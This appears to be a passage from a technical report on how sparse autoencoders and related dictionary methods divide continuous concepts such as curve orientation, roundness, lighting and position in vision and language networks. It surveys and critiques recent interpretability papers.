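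Uneven data also help determine the boundaries. When there are many atoms and one is active at a time, the best width for a tile is inversely proportional to the cube root of the data density. Where shapes are eight times as common, the tiles should be half as wide. If the data form separate clusters, the boundaries can fall in the gaps. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. If we idealise the days as seven equally spaced points, they need seven atoms, and rotating those atoms would raise the error. Splitting this circle recovers real categories.

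### Sharing features out among concepts

A dictionary has to represent many concepts, so atoms that tile one manifold are not available for the others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat this as a problem of allocating atoms among concepts in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They worked at Goodfire, the company behind much of the recent research on concept manifolds. Their "latents" are what this report calls the SAE's features, and their "features" are the network's concepts.

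Their model assumes that each SAE feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy subspaces at right angles to one another. The total loss is then a sum over concepts:

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where p₁ is how often the first concept occurs, n₁ is the number of SAE features that serve it, and L₁(n₁) is the loss that remains with that many. The numbers n₁, n₂ and so on must add up to the width of the dictionary, N. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption and overlapping directions violate these assumptions.

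If every concept is either present or absent, an SAE needs only one feature for each. With N features, it is best to assign one to each of the N most common concepts, and a wider dictionary has room for rarer ones. When a concept varies continuously along a manifold, many features can each cover a small part of it, and even the thousandth can still lower the loss a little.

Two exponents determine how this competition ends.

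- α describes how quickly concepts become rare. The frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α).
- β describes how quickly tiling pays off. The loss on a manifold with n tiles is proportional to n^−β, so a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly over a very long range.

The loss is lowest when one more tile would reduce it by the same amount for every concept. The number of tiles for a concept is then proportional to its frequency to the power 1/(1+β). A concept that occurs 100 times as often as another gets about 5 times as many tiles if β is 2, and about 80 times as many if β is 0.05.

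When β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues call the case where β is less than α the pathological regime. The number of concepts found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of SAE features that capture a new concept falls towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide yields only five times as many concepts.

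They also simulated a single manifold, which was the most common concept, alongside other concepts that were each either present or absent. They set α to 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because about 97 million features went to the manifold. We can reproduce this figure by finding the point where the next tile lowers the loss as much as the next undiscovered concept. The n-th tile lowers the loss by about βn^−(1+β), and the j-th concept lowers it by j^−1.5, on the same scale. For β = 0.05 and 100 million features in total, the two are equal at about 2.9 million concepts.

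The circle takes up far fewer features. Its error falls as 1/n², so β is 2, and the same calculation gives it about 13,000 tiles, leaving almost all of the 100 million features for other concepts. By the standard of Michaud and colleagues this is harmless, since the SAE misses very little. But someone who wants one feature for edge angle would still find the angle split across about 13,000. The model covers only how many concepts an SAE finds, which is a separate aim from keeping a graded concept whole.

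Manifolds with more dimensions have a smaller β because the same number of tiles leaves wider gaps. With one active feature, the error on a manifold of D dimensions falls roughly as n^(−2/D). Roundness alone has one dimension, but if a network stored it with size, orientation and contrast on one curved manifold, the pressure to keep tiling would be much stronger.

Neither exponent is known for real networks. Michaud and colleagues plotted how often features are active in two SAEs for the language model Gemma, and the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula makes the slope −(1+α), so these slopes would put α below zero, outside the range their model allows. They also consider how fast language models improve with size, which might imply an α between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.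 They leave open which regime real SAEs are in.

### Trained SAEs on circles, spheres and shells

Michaud and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to measure how the loss falls in practice. For a circle, they used ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the strengths. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into progressively shorter arcs, and the loss fell slightly each time. It levelled off only after dozens of features, as expected from the sums of strengths in the table above.

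On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the measured β was about 0.05, which is low enough to cause the pathological regime unless α is even lower.

The result changed when the distance from the origin also varied. For points sampled from thick shells, at distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling once the SAE had about twice as many features as the shell had dimensions. This is the number needed for one atom in each direction along every axis. In a plane it would be four, as in the exact solution for the circle, which has atoms pointing east, north, west and south. An SAE with a different activation function, JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero, gave the same result.

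Varying distance is probably more realistic, because distance from the origin in a multidimensional feature represents intensity, as Olah proposed, and a concept's intensity usually varies between inputs. Michaud and colleagues think the shell experiment is probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds spoil real SAEs. If a network stores roundness as an angle and contrast or confidence as a distance, the experiment suggests that an SAE might learn one atom for "round" and one for "angular" and use both for shapes in between.

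This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result. All the points on a ray can share an atom whatever their distance from the origin, so an ideal code on a shell should still gain from more tiles. The encoder is a likely explanation, because it has a restriction that Dorrell's ideal codes don't have. A ReLU feature is active when the activation extends far enough along the feature's direction, so a feature that responds only within 22.5 degrees of that direction at distance 1 needs a threshold of 0.92. At distance 2, the same feature is active within 62 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it is never active. One threshold cannot mark out the same arc at every distance, which makes narrow tiles impractical.

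If this explanation is right, the shell result may not hold for TopK SAEs, which keep only the features with the highest scores. If the scores include no added constants, doubling an activation doubles every score, so the SAE keeps the same features at every distance from the origin in a given direction. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on the shells. They also note that a real manifold may ripple through many extra dimensions, and they don't know how an SAE would treat one that does.

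They also looked for tiles in real networks by measuring how closely each atom's direction matches that of its nearest neighbour. In SAEs for Gemma, few atoms had a near-duplicate. They then trained an SAE with 7,680 features on one layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, and found that a meaningful fraction of the atoms had a neighbour in almost the same direction. Narrow tiles would produce this pattern, but so would copies of the same feature, which the penalty hardly discourages, and the measurement cannot distinguish the two.

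### The geometry that each type of SAE presupposes

The difference between ReLU and TopK is an instance of a more general result. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that a feature can be monosemantic only if the region of activation space where it is active matches the way the network arranges the concept. Each encoder permits only certain regions, so choosing an encoder means making an assumption about how the network arranges concepts.

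| Type of SAE | Region in which a feature is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | A set of pyramid-shaped cones | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

The assumption about dimensions comes from TopK's fixed number of active features. A concept stored along a line needs one active feature, while a concept stored on a circle needs two to be reconstructed exactly. A ReLU SAE can vary the number of active features to match, but a TopK SAE uses k features for every patch, whether it shows plain sky or a shape that varies in several ways at once. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can handle concepts of different dimensions but not curved boundaries between concepts, while TopK SAEs can handle curved boundaries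 but not different dimensions. They tested this on artificial data and on activations from real models, and designed another SAE, SpaDE, to handle both.

A finding such as "the SAE split roundness into five features" therefore depends partly on the type of SAE. A different type might find two features in the same network, even if both SAEs reconstructed the activations equally well.

A group of features can be more selective than any of its members. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when ReLU features can pick out exactly that set. One feature can do so if a flat boundary separates the examples from everything else. Several features that must all be active can do so if no other data lie within the examples' convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them.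 If roundness lies along a line, a feature for "at least this round" and another for "at most that round" can together isolate the half-round shapes in the middle, which neither could do alone.

More boundaries also allow a closer fit to a curved region. For a smooth convex region of r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error can fall as m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of features in the group. At this rate, doubling m cuts the error to a quarter in two dimensions, but only to a half in three. These proofs show that suitable features exist, but not that training finds them. The team's experiments include photographs embedded by the vision model DINOv3, but the concepts in those photographs were ten object classes rather than graded properties.

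### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

So far, each manifold has had its own dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues, whose paper also comes from Goodfire, allow manifolds to overlap, as concepts do under superposition. They describe an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here m₁ is a point on the first manifold, f₁ maps it into activation space, and the sum includes only the few manifolds present for the input. The team offers the mixture as a model it can analyse and does not claim that networks must work this way.

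The model distinguishes the dimensions of a manifold from those of the flat space around it. One number, the angle, specifies a point on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so it needs two directions. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has two dimensions but needs four directions in the form used in the model. An SAE compactly captures a manifold if one small fixed group of atoms, no larger than the number of directions the manifold needs, rebuilds every point on it to within a chosen error.

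Their subspace-recovery theorem gives conditions under which this happens for a manifold in a space of k dimensions.

- The dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly that space.
- The overlap between any two atoms in the dictionary, measured as the size of their cosine similarity, is less than 1/(2k−1).
- The SAE rebuilds the manifold with an error of at most λ.

An ideal sparse code then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. To meet the condition on overlap, any two atoms must be more than 70 degrees apart for a circle, where k is 2, and more than 82 degrees apart for a torus in four dimensions. A dictionary that tiles a circle with eight evenly spaced atoms fails this condition because neighbouring atoms are only 45 degrees apart.

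The theorem therefore assumes that training has already found the right atoms, and gives no reason to think that it will. Bhalla and colleagues also prove it for an idealised procedure that selects atoms one by one for each input, rather than for the encoder that an SAE trains. Unlike an SAE, that procedure allows negative strengths. Two atoms span a plane, but with non-negative strengths they cover only the wedge between them. An SAE needs at least three atoms to rebuild a circle around the origin, so it can't literally meet the definition of compact capture in that case.

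Besides compact capture, the same framework describes two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution. In shattering, each atom covers its own patch of the manifold and the patches hardly overlap. Moving along the manifold switches one atom off and the next one on, as in the circle with 24 atoms and one active. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point, the active group changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group covers the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish the regimes by which atoms are active together: all of them in compact capture, hardly any in shattering, and a mixture in dilution.

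Dilution is the worst of these outcomes for finding monosemantic features. A shattered circle at least has features with clear, narrow meanings, and a compactly captured circle has a small set of coordinates that a researcher can study together. With dilution, a feature is neither a narrow category nor a coordinate for the whole property, and its meaning depends on which other features are active.

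A dictionary could use points instead of directions, as clustering does, and place them as landmarks along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such landmarks cannot recover separate manifolds once these are added together, because each landmark represents a particular combination. Ten levels of roundness and ten of colour would need 100 landmarks to cover every combination, whereas separate sets of directions would need only 20 atoms. Most of their analysis therefore concerns SAEs that use directions.

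### A test with 48 known manifolds

To see which regime training leads to, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed them at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a very small amount of noise.

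They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such sums, varying the number of active features, k, from 3 to 25. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they selected the few atoms whose directions best matched it, discarded the activations of all other atoms, and measured how much of the manifold's variation the selected atoms rebuilt. A score near 1 indicates compact capture when the number of selected atoms equals the number of dimensions in the manifold's space.

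The SAEs went through all three regimes. With few active features, they shattered the manifolds. With an intermediate number, a compact set of atoms spanned each manifold's space. With many, redundant atoms became active at each point and the manifolds were diluted. The reasoning about the circle applies here too. An SAE that can activate only one atom per manifold has to tile it, while one that can activate two or three can use them as coordinates. Additional atoms have no clear function.

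The best number of active features is less clear and seems to depend on how it is measured. The capture score peaked near k = 4, which leaves only one active atom for each manifold present. Each manifold needs one to four directions, so rebuilding four of them from compact groups should take about ten active atoms on average. When Bhalla and colleagues looked at which atoms are active together, the groups were clearest at k between 8 and 16, closer to that estimate.

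These data were also easier than a real network's are likely to be. If a line segment needs one direction, the 48 manifolds need 126 directions in total, so they could have fitted into 128 dimensions without overlapping. The paper defines superposition as beginning only when the total exceeds the number of dimensions, although manifolds placed at random do overlap. Even with these easier data, an SAE captured the manifolds compactly only within a narrow range of k, and a researcher who didn't already know the manifolds would have had no capture score to help choose k.

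### Dilution in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the same score to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one graded or ordered property, such as a temperature, a person's age, a year or a colour. They recorded the activations at layer 19 and trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and the analysis included only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations. This excluded SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues had designed for curved boundaries and mixed dimensions, because it explained about 62 per cent.

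None of the SAEs showed compact capture. As the researchers added atoms, the share of variation reconstructed kept rising even after the number of atoms was well above the number of dimensions each manifold needs. Individual features responded to limited, overlapping parts of a range. The researchers concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

The published curve is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so it is limited evidence about any one property. Temperature is the closest match to roundness in this set, because it has two ends and the paper lists its geometry as a line. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, shows two temperature features. One, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the range, and the other, for extreme heat, is active at the opposite end. They look like the pair of opposite features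 that Dorrell predicts for a property stored along a line, although two features do not show how the SAE covers the temperatures in between.

The settings may also have contributed to the result. Every dictionary had at least 32,768 atoms, and the TopK versions kept between 64 and 256 features active. In the artificial data, dilution appeared when too many features were active. The Llama experiment did not include a search for a narrower or sparser SAE that might capture the model's manifolds compactly, so we cannot tell how much of the dilution is avoidable. Bhalla and colleagues recommend new methods that treat a geometric object as the basic unit. Until those exist, they recommend grouping SAE features after training.

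Goodfire says SAEs show dilution on "actual neural network representations", but it tested this only on a language model, and some of what it found may come from text. On the manifold for years, for instance, most SAEs had some features that activated once every ten years, following the last digit, and others for the decade. That division reflects how we write numbers, and a picture of a pebble contains nothing similar that would divide its roundness into steps.

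## Curve orientation and shape in real image networks

Curve orientation, the direction in which a curve bulges, is the continuous property that researchers have studied most closely in a vision network. A curve shaped like the letter C bulges to the left. Rotating it half a turn makes it bulge to the right, and only a full turn restores the original. Orientation therefore lies on a circle, the case in which theory gives the least guidance about where one feature should end and the next begin. Most of this work uses InceptionV1, the image classifier that researchers set out to study neuron by neuron in the Distill series.

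### Ten neurons that detect curves

The Circuits team described ten curve detectors in the mixed3b layer of InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs but not explicitly to detect curves. When the team generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, the images showed curves every time, even when the procedure was adjusted to produce more varied images. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation, and brightness, texture and colour have little effect on its response.

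The team sampled photographs at every level of one neuron's activation. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the preferred orientation, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Images with activations near zero showed mostly straight lines, along with some curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. A member of the team also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors, such as subtle curves the sorter had missed, and to noisy images.

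The team drew artificial curves and varied their orientation and radius, because photographs don't come with measurements of either. Some of these drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average. As a curve turned, one neuron's response rose and fell in a bell shape, and the next neuron's response rose as the first one's fell. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded weakly to straight edges, but only in a narrow band of orientations. The band was wider for tightly bent curves because such a curve contains more orientations, and a full circle contains all of them. The responses were not perfectly smooth, and barely visible changes to a drawing could shift them by several standard deviations.

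Another set of drawings changed gradually from sharp corners to smooth arcs, like the imagined series from squares to circles. The rounder the drawing, the higher the neuron's peak response. A real neuron's response can therefore vary with a graded property of shape. But it also depends on orientation, so a moderate response could come from a curve that is slightly turned, too flat, or broken by a corner. This is the same ambiguity described in the roundness argument.

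Several neurons together can resolve part of this ambiguity. Suppose each neuron's response to a curve θ degrees from its preferred orientation is (1 + cos 4θ)/2, which falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0 at 45 degrees. If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and two or three would respond to any curve. A curve 9 degrees from one detector's preferred orientation and 27 degrees from the next would produce responses of 0.90 and 0.35. If the curve were fainter and both responses halved, their ratio would still give the orientation.

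### What a sparse autoencoder added

The ten neurons' preferred orientations are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Neurons like these are natural candidates for superposition, since an SAE might separate the two orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested this with SAEs trained on five early layers. The SAE for mixed3b had eight times as many features as the layer's activations had dimensions. Gorton measured how its features responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as the Circuits team had done with the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations where no single neuron's response peaked.

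An SAE split one double curve neuron mainly into three features: a single-curve detector for each of the two orientations and another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature's maximum strength fell, while the maximum strengths of the two single-curve features grew. This supports the idea that the neuron combines two separate detectors. It also shows that the way an SAE divides curves depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

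Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The SAE covered only one of mixed3b's parallel branches, the one with 5 × 5 filters, where curve detectors are concentrated. When she later trained SAEs on the whole layer, even the most specialised features had only about 80 per cent of their weight in that branch. The directions of the new curve detectors are therefore probably incomplete, although their responses to the drawings remain valid.

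### One block for all orientations

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the neurons and the SAE features are fragments of a single curve manifold. The paper comes from Goodfire, and the lead researcher of the original curve study is a co-author. The researchers used a block-sparse featurizer, a dictionary method that switches groups of directions, called blocks, on or off as a whole. One block of 16 dimensions was active for artificial curves at every orientation, and its contribution to the activation traced a closed loop as the curve turned.

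A plain circle would need only two of the 16 dimensions. To find out how the block used the others, the team divided the loop into harmonics. Anything that repeats after a full turn is a sum of waves that complete one cycle per turn, two cycles, three cycles and so on, and each of these waves is a harmonic. If m(θ) is the block's contribution for a curve at orientation θ, measured from its average, then

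m(θ) = a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ + a₂ cos 2θ + b₂ sin 2θ + …

where a₁, b₁ and the rest are fixed vectors. The terms with a₁ and b₁ form the first harmonic, which traces one loop in a plane during a full turn. The second harmonic traces its loop twice and the third three times. These harmonics carry 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance.

The higher harmonics move similar orientations further apart, so later layers could distinguish them more easily. On a plain circle, the representations of two curves 30 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.87. With the block's harmonics, the average similarity is about 0.57. This is an example of the rippling through extra dimensions that Michaud and colleagues considered.

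However, any closed loop can be written as a sum of harmonics, and pure noise would put some variance in each of them. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the block's output with a null baseline, the result expected if the network represented only a plain circle plus noise. To build this baseline, they kept the first harmonic of the network's response, replaced everything else with random noise of equal total variance, and passed the result through the same block. The table gives the percentage of variance in each harmonic. Its last row is calculated from the bell-shaped response (1 + cos 4θ)/2, not measured.

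| Source of the response | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Curve block, given a plain circle | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve block, given a circle plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bell-shaped detectors (calculated) | 37 | 29 | 19 | 10 |

The noise spreads over about 900 harmonics, leaving 0.04 per cent in each. The second harmonic in the real block is more than 400 times as large as that, which rules out random noise as the source of the higher harmonics. The test with a plain circle shows that the block doesn't create them either, so they come from the network.

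But the baseline does not rule out a family of separate detectors. Any detector whose response is narrower than a cosine wave has higher harmonics, and moving its peak to another orientation does not change their sizes. A set of detectors with the bell-shaped response would have 37, 29, 19 and 10 per cent of its variance in the first four harmonics, however many detectors there were. The network's response has 44, 26, 17 and 7 per cent. The harmonics are therefore about what we would expect from neurons like those the Circuits team described. They describe the population's response exactly, but they do not show that the network uses a harmonic code instead of detectors.

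### Why some neurons repeat every 180 degrees

Harmonics also help to explain why some families of curve neurons in the Distill series respond the same way after half a turn. Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, attributes this to the neurons following the second harmonic. Since cos 2θ is the same at 0 and 180 degrees, a neuron that follows it responds the same way to a curve and its reversed version.

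Such a response arises because a curve that bulges left and one that bulges right both run vertically at their midpoints. A neuron that detects the line's tilt but not which way it bends will respond to both. The Circuits team found weaker versions of this response in the two layers before mixed3b, where curve detectors have a main peak and a small "echo" on the opposite side.

A mixture of harmonics also produces a strong peak and a weak echo at the opposite orientation. For example, a neuron whose input is cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ receives 2.5 at its preferred orientation, −1.5 at right angles to it and 0.5 at the opposite orientation. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, leaving only the peak and the echo. The curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, so the network seems to resolve the direction of the bulge over successive layers.

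### Separate detectors or pieces of one variable

These results can be interpreted in two ways. Each neuron or SAE feature may be a detector with its own meaning, such as "curve bulging up and to the left", that is active for a range of orientations around that one. Or the features may be pieces of a single variable, orientation, and the method determines how many pieces there are.

The block's existence is weaker evidence for the single-variable reading than it may seem, because the ten curve neurons span at most ten dimensions and a block of 16 has room for all of them even if the network uses them separately. However, Fel and colleagues did not tell the method to group these neurons. It measures sparsity by counting active blocks rather than active directions, so it favours grouping directions that are often active together, as neighbouring curve detectors are. The result shows that the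 detectors form a family, as the Circuits team had already concluded from the detectors' tuning, and that an automatic method can recover it.

The claim about the number of pieces is much stronger for SAE features than for neurons, because in theory an SAE will tile a circle even if the network does not. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues extend this explanation to the neurons and attribute both tilings to a sparsity assumption that doesn't fit curved concepts. But InceptionV1 learned the ten neurons while training to classify images, without an SAE, and it applies ReLU to each neuron separately. So the neurons' peaks are properties of the network, even if another training run might have put them elsewhere.

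A single detector counts as monosemantic if "one meaning" is defined as one category, but not if it is defined as one variable. Neither definition establishes whether the network uses categories or variables.

Whether the natural unit is a single curve detector or the whole population depends on how later layers use the curve neurons. It would be the single detector if most neurons in the next layer had a large weight on one detector and small weights on its neighbours. If the weights instead changed smoothly across the family, it would be the population, and a later neuron could respond most strongly to an orientation between the peaks of two neighbouring detectors.

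An intervention would be a more direct test. Researchers could take the activation for a curve at 0 degrees, replace the block's contribution with the one for a curve at 20 degrees, and leave everything else unchanged. If later layers use the population, they should respond as they do to a real curve at 20 degrees. If changing only the detector that responds most to the turn had nearly the same effect, that would support the detector interpretation. Removing only the second harmonic would show whether later layers depend on it.

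Fel and colleagues did not intervene on the curve block, and they describe their analysis before a later experiment on image generation as "purely statistical". The Circuits team's work hints at how later layers use curve detectors. One neuron in the next layer seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a detector for tilted circles. A cup's rim contains curves of every orientation, each in its own place. A neuron that detects the whole rim presumably combines several curve detectors, but it may combine them as separate parts rather than as values of one variable.

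A network could also use a rim detector to recognise round things without a direction for roundness. The detector would respond to the right curves in the right places, and its response could fall gradually as a circle became more elongated or gained corners.

### Human judgements of shape

Psychologists have studied graded shape more directly, by asking people how similar objects look. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021), in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe an experiment by Bechberger and Scheibel that used 60 line drawings of everyday objects from 12 categories, such as birds, buildings and insects. The drawings matched in object size, position and orientation. Together, 62 people rated the visual similarity of every pair. Bechberger and Scheibel averaged these ratings and applied multidimensional scaling, which represents each drawing as a point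 and places similar drawings close together.

They judged three to five dimensions to be a good compromise between compactness and accuracy. People had also rated the drawings for aspect ratio, line curvature and orientation, and the researchers could interpret each rating as a linear direction in the space. The drawings tend to become more elongated along one direction, for example, and their lines more curved along another.

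This is evidence that graded properties of shape can lie along lines, which is the simplest case for an SAE. The separate directions for aspect ratio and line curvature make it more plausible that a network has directions for elongation and for corners but none for roundness as a whole. But these directions come from human judgements, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to classify images to learn the same ones.

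Bechberger and Kühnberger tested how well a convolutional network, the same broad type as InceptionV1, could predict where a drawing lies in the four-dimensional version of this space. They trained one network to classify sketches and another to compress and redraw them. For each, they fitted a linear map from the network's internal representation to the four coordinates. They then trained new networks to do the original task and predict the coordinates at the same time. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average position. All scores are for drawings not used in training.

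| Network's original task | Plain linear map | Best regularised linear map | Trained on the coordinates too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sketches | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Redrawing sketches | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The linear maps are the more relevant test here because their networks had never seen the human ratings. A linear map could recover about half of the variation in the shape space from the classifier's representation. The network that redrew sketches did much worse, perhaps because it also had to preserve details that have little to do with overall shape. Joint training helped in both cases, but it only shows what a network can learn when it is given the ratings. The best result, 0.61, was for a two-dimensional space, and the researchers considered even that "clearly not good enough for practical applications".

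With only 60 rated drawings, it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the networks rather than the shortage of data. The scores also combine all the coordinates, so they don't measure how well the networks represented line curvature alone.

### Curvature in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also describes curve detectors among the features of vision transformers. The researchers drew curves of varying angle and curvature in each patch and recorded how strongly each feature responded. For each angle, they kept only the highest response across all the images. This shows which orientation a feature responds to most strongly, but it discards the effect of curvature, which matters more for roundness.

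*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing curvature. Its test images contain two regions separated by an arc, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, has to identify the region on the convex side. For the vision transformer DINOv2-L, a probe trained on natural images was correct 68 per cent of the time and one trained on images with arcs 94 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for a rule based on area. The activations therefore contain information about which way a boundary bends. The test does not measure whether they also represent how much it bends, or whether a single direction in the activations represents the amount of bending across different objects.

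A successful probe for the degree of roundness would not settle that last point. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks whose inputs depended on two known variables. A linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once the network had about 100 units. In an untrained network with 1,024 units, the variables accounted for only about 20 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 99 per cent in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The probe found a usable direction in both networks, although only the trained one was organised around the variables.

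Kutluozen and colleagues therefore recommend also checking how much of the activation the variable explains and whether the probe still works on a different kind of image. For roundness, the second check could mean training a probe on line drawings and testing it on photographs. A low score would not prove that the network ignores roundness, because a property stored along a curve also scores low on these checks.

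## Lighting, number and 3D objects: continuous or discrete representations

A network might represent roundness as a few separate states, such as "angular", "rounded" and "round", and jump from one to the next as a shape changes. An SAE that found a feature for each state would then have found the network's own divisions, and the boundaries that Kondapaneni and colleagues consider arbitrary would have definite locations. Recent experiments have tested whether networks represent other graded properties smoothly or in steps, with conflicting results.

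### Sunlight and shadow in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire chose lighting because a renderer can set it exactly. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving the sun around each one and raising it from 15 to 90 degrees above the horizon. They passed the images to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and applied a block-sparse featurizer with three-dimensional blocks to its last-layer patch activations. They ranked the blocks by how closely each one's contribution varied with the lighting across all twelve models.

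Two blocks were active on every model. One followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and the other followed the amount of cast shadow. As the sun moved round, the length of the first block's contribution rose and fell with the true luminance at every elevation. This looks like a continuum that doesn't depend on the object.

Fel and colleagues picked these blocks because they followed the light, which partly explains the match. If each block were equally likely to grow stronger or weaker with more light on any one object, about one in 4,096 would grow stronger on all twelve by luck. The paper's DINOv3 dictionaries have between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks, so we would expect one to eight such blocks. But these blocks follow a whole curve at several elevations, which is a much stricter test, so luck is an unlikely explanation. We still don't know how well they would follow the light on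 a new object. Choosing the blocks on six of the objects and measuring them on the other six would give an estimate.

The design also leaves open whether a block represents lighting or only pixel brightness. Moving the sun changes both, so a block that only measured brightness would also do well. Comparing a white teapot in weak light with a grey one in strong light would separate the two. It is also unclear whether each patch responds continuously. A single curve has to pool the many patches in each image, so it can rise smoothly as more patches switch on, even if each patch is only ever "lit" or "unlit".

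Fel and colleagues add that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity, but they did not measure this on the renderings. Their own result gives some reason to doubt it, because one SAE feature would be enough if the contribution kept the same direction and only its length followed luminance. An SAE would need several features if the direction also changed with luminance. The paper describes the position within the block as ordering the degree of illumination, which suggests that the direction changes somewhat, but it does not report how much.

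### Bands of position in a model of 3D objects

The main evidence for discrete states comes from *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, in which Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dora-VAE, an autoencoder for 3D objects rather than pictures. Dora-VAE takes points from an object's surface, selects 4,096 that are well spread out, and computes a vector of 64 numbers for each. Its decoder rebuilds the object from these vectors by predicting which places in space are solid. The main SAE had 512 features, with an average of eight active per vector, and was trained on data from 53,000 objects.

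Each vector belongs to a known point, so Miao and colleagues could colour an object by the strength of a feature. Most features marked position, and a typical one was active in one or more bands across a single axis rather than growing steadily stronger along it. The researchers point out that three features, one per axis, could have represented position continuously. They conclude that the network tends to use features that are either on or off.

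They also describe 18 features, which they say they picked at random. Judging by eye, they think nine encode position along an axis, four encode the smoothness of surfaces facing a particular way, such as right or up, two encode edges, and three have no clear meaning. The smoothness features are the closest to roundness, but none of them covers smoothness in general.

To test for discreteness, they gradually removed features and watched the output.

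1. For each object, they chose 16 features, favouring those active at many points. This gave 848,000 tests.
2. They subtracted a fraction t of the feature's contribution from every vector, raising t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They changed the original vectors, so the SAE's own reconstruction error played no part.
3. They decoded the result and measured the mean squared error of the rebuilt object.
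4. They rescaled the error to run from 0 to 1 and called the value of t where it reached 0.5 the transition point.

The error typically rose along an S-shaped curve. The transition was sharper for features with a larger total effect, and their transition points clustered around t = 0.5. Features with a small effect had transition points on either side of 0.5, which the researchers tentatively attribute to interference between features that share dimensions.

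Individual objects also changed abruptly. When the researchers removed a feature that mainly marks one end of the z-axis, parts of a bench vanished and reappeared elsewhere without passing through the space between. When they replaced one height feature with another of equal strength, a cobblestone path moved up and kept its shape. These interventions show that the features affect what the decoder builds and are not just correlated with position.

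### Where the jumps could come from

A continuous representation can also produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose the decoder computes a score s for each place in space and converts it to a probability of being solid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and that removing a feature lowers s steadily from 5 to −5. The rescaled squared error at that place is then less than 1 per cent after a quarter of the removal, 25 per cent after half and 87 per cent after three-quarters. Any decoder that has to separate solid from empty space must turn continuous inputs into nearly binary outputs at some stage.

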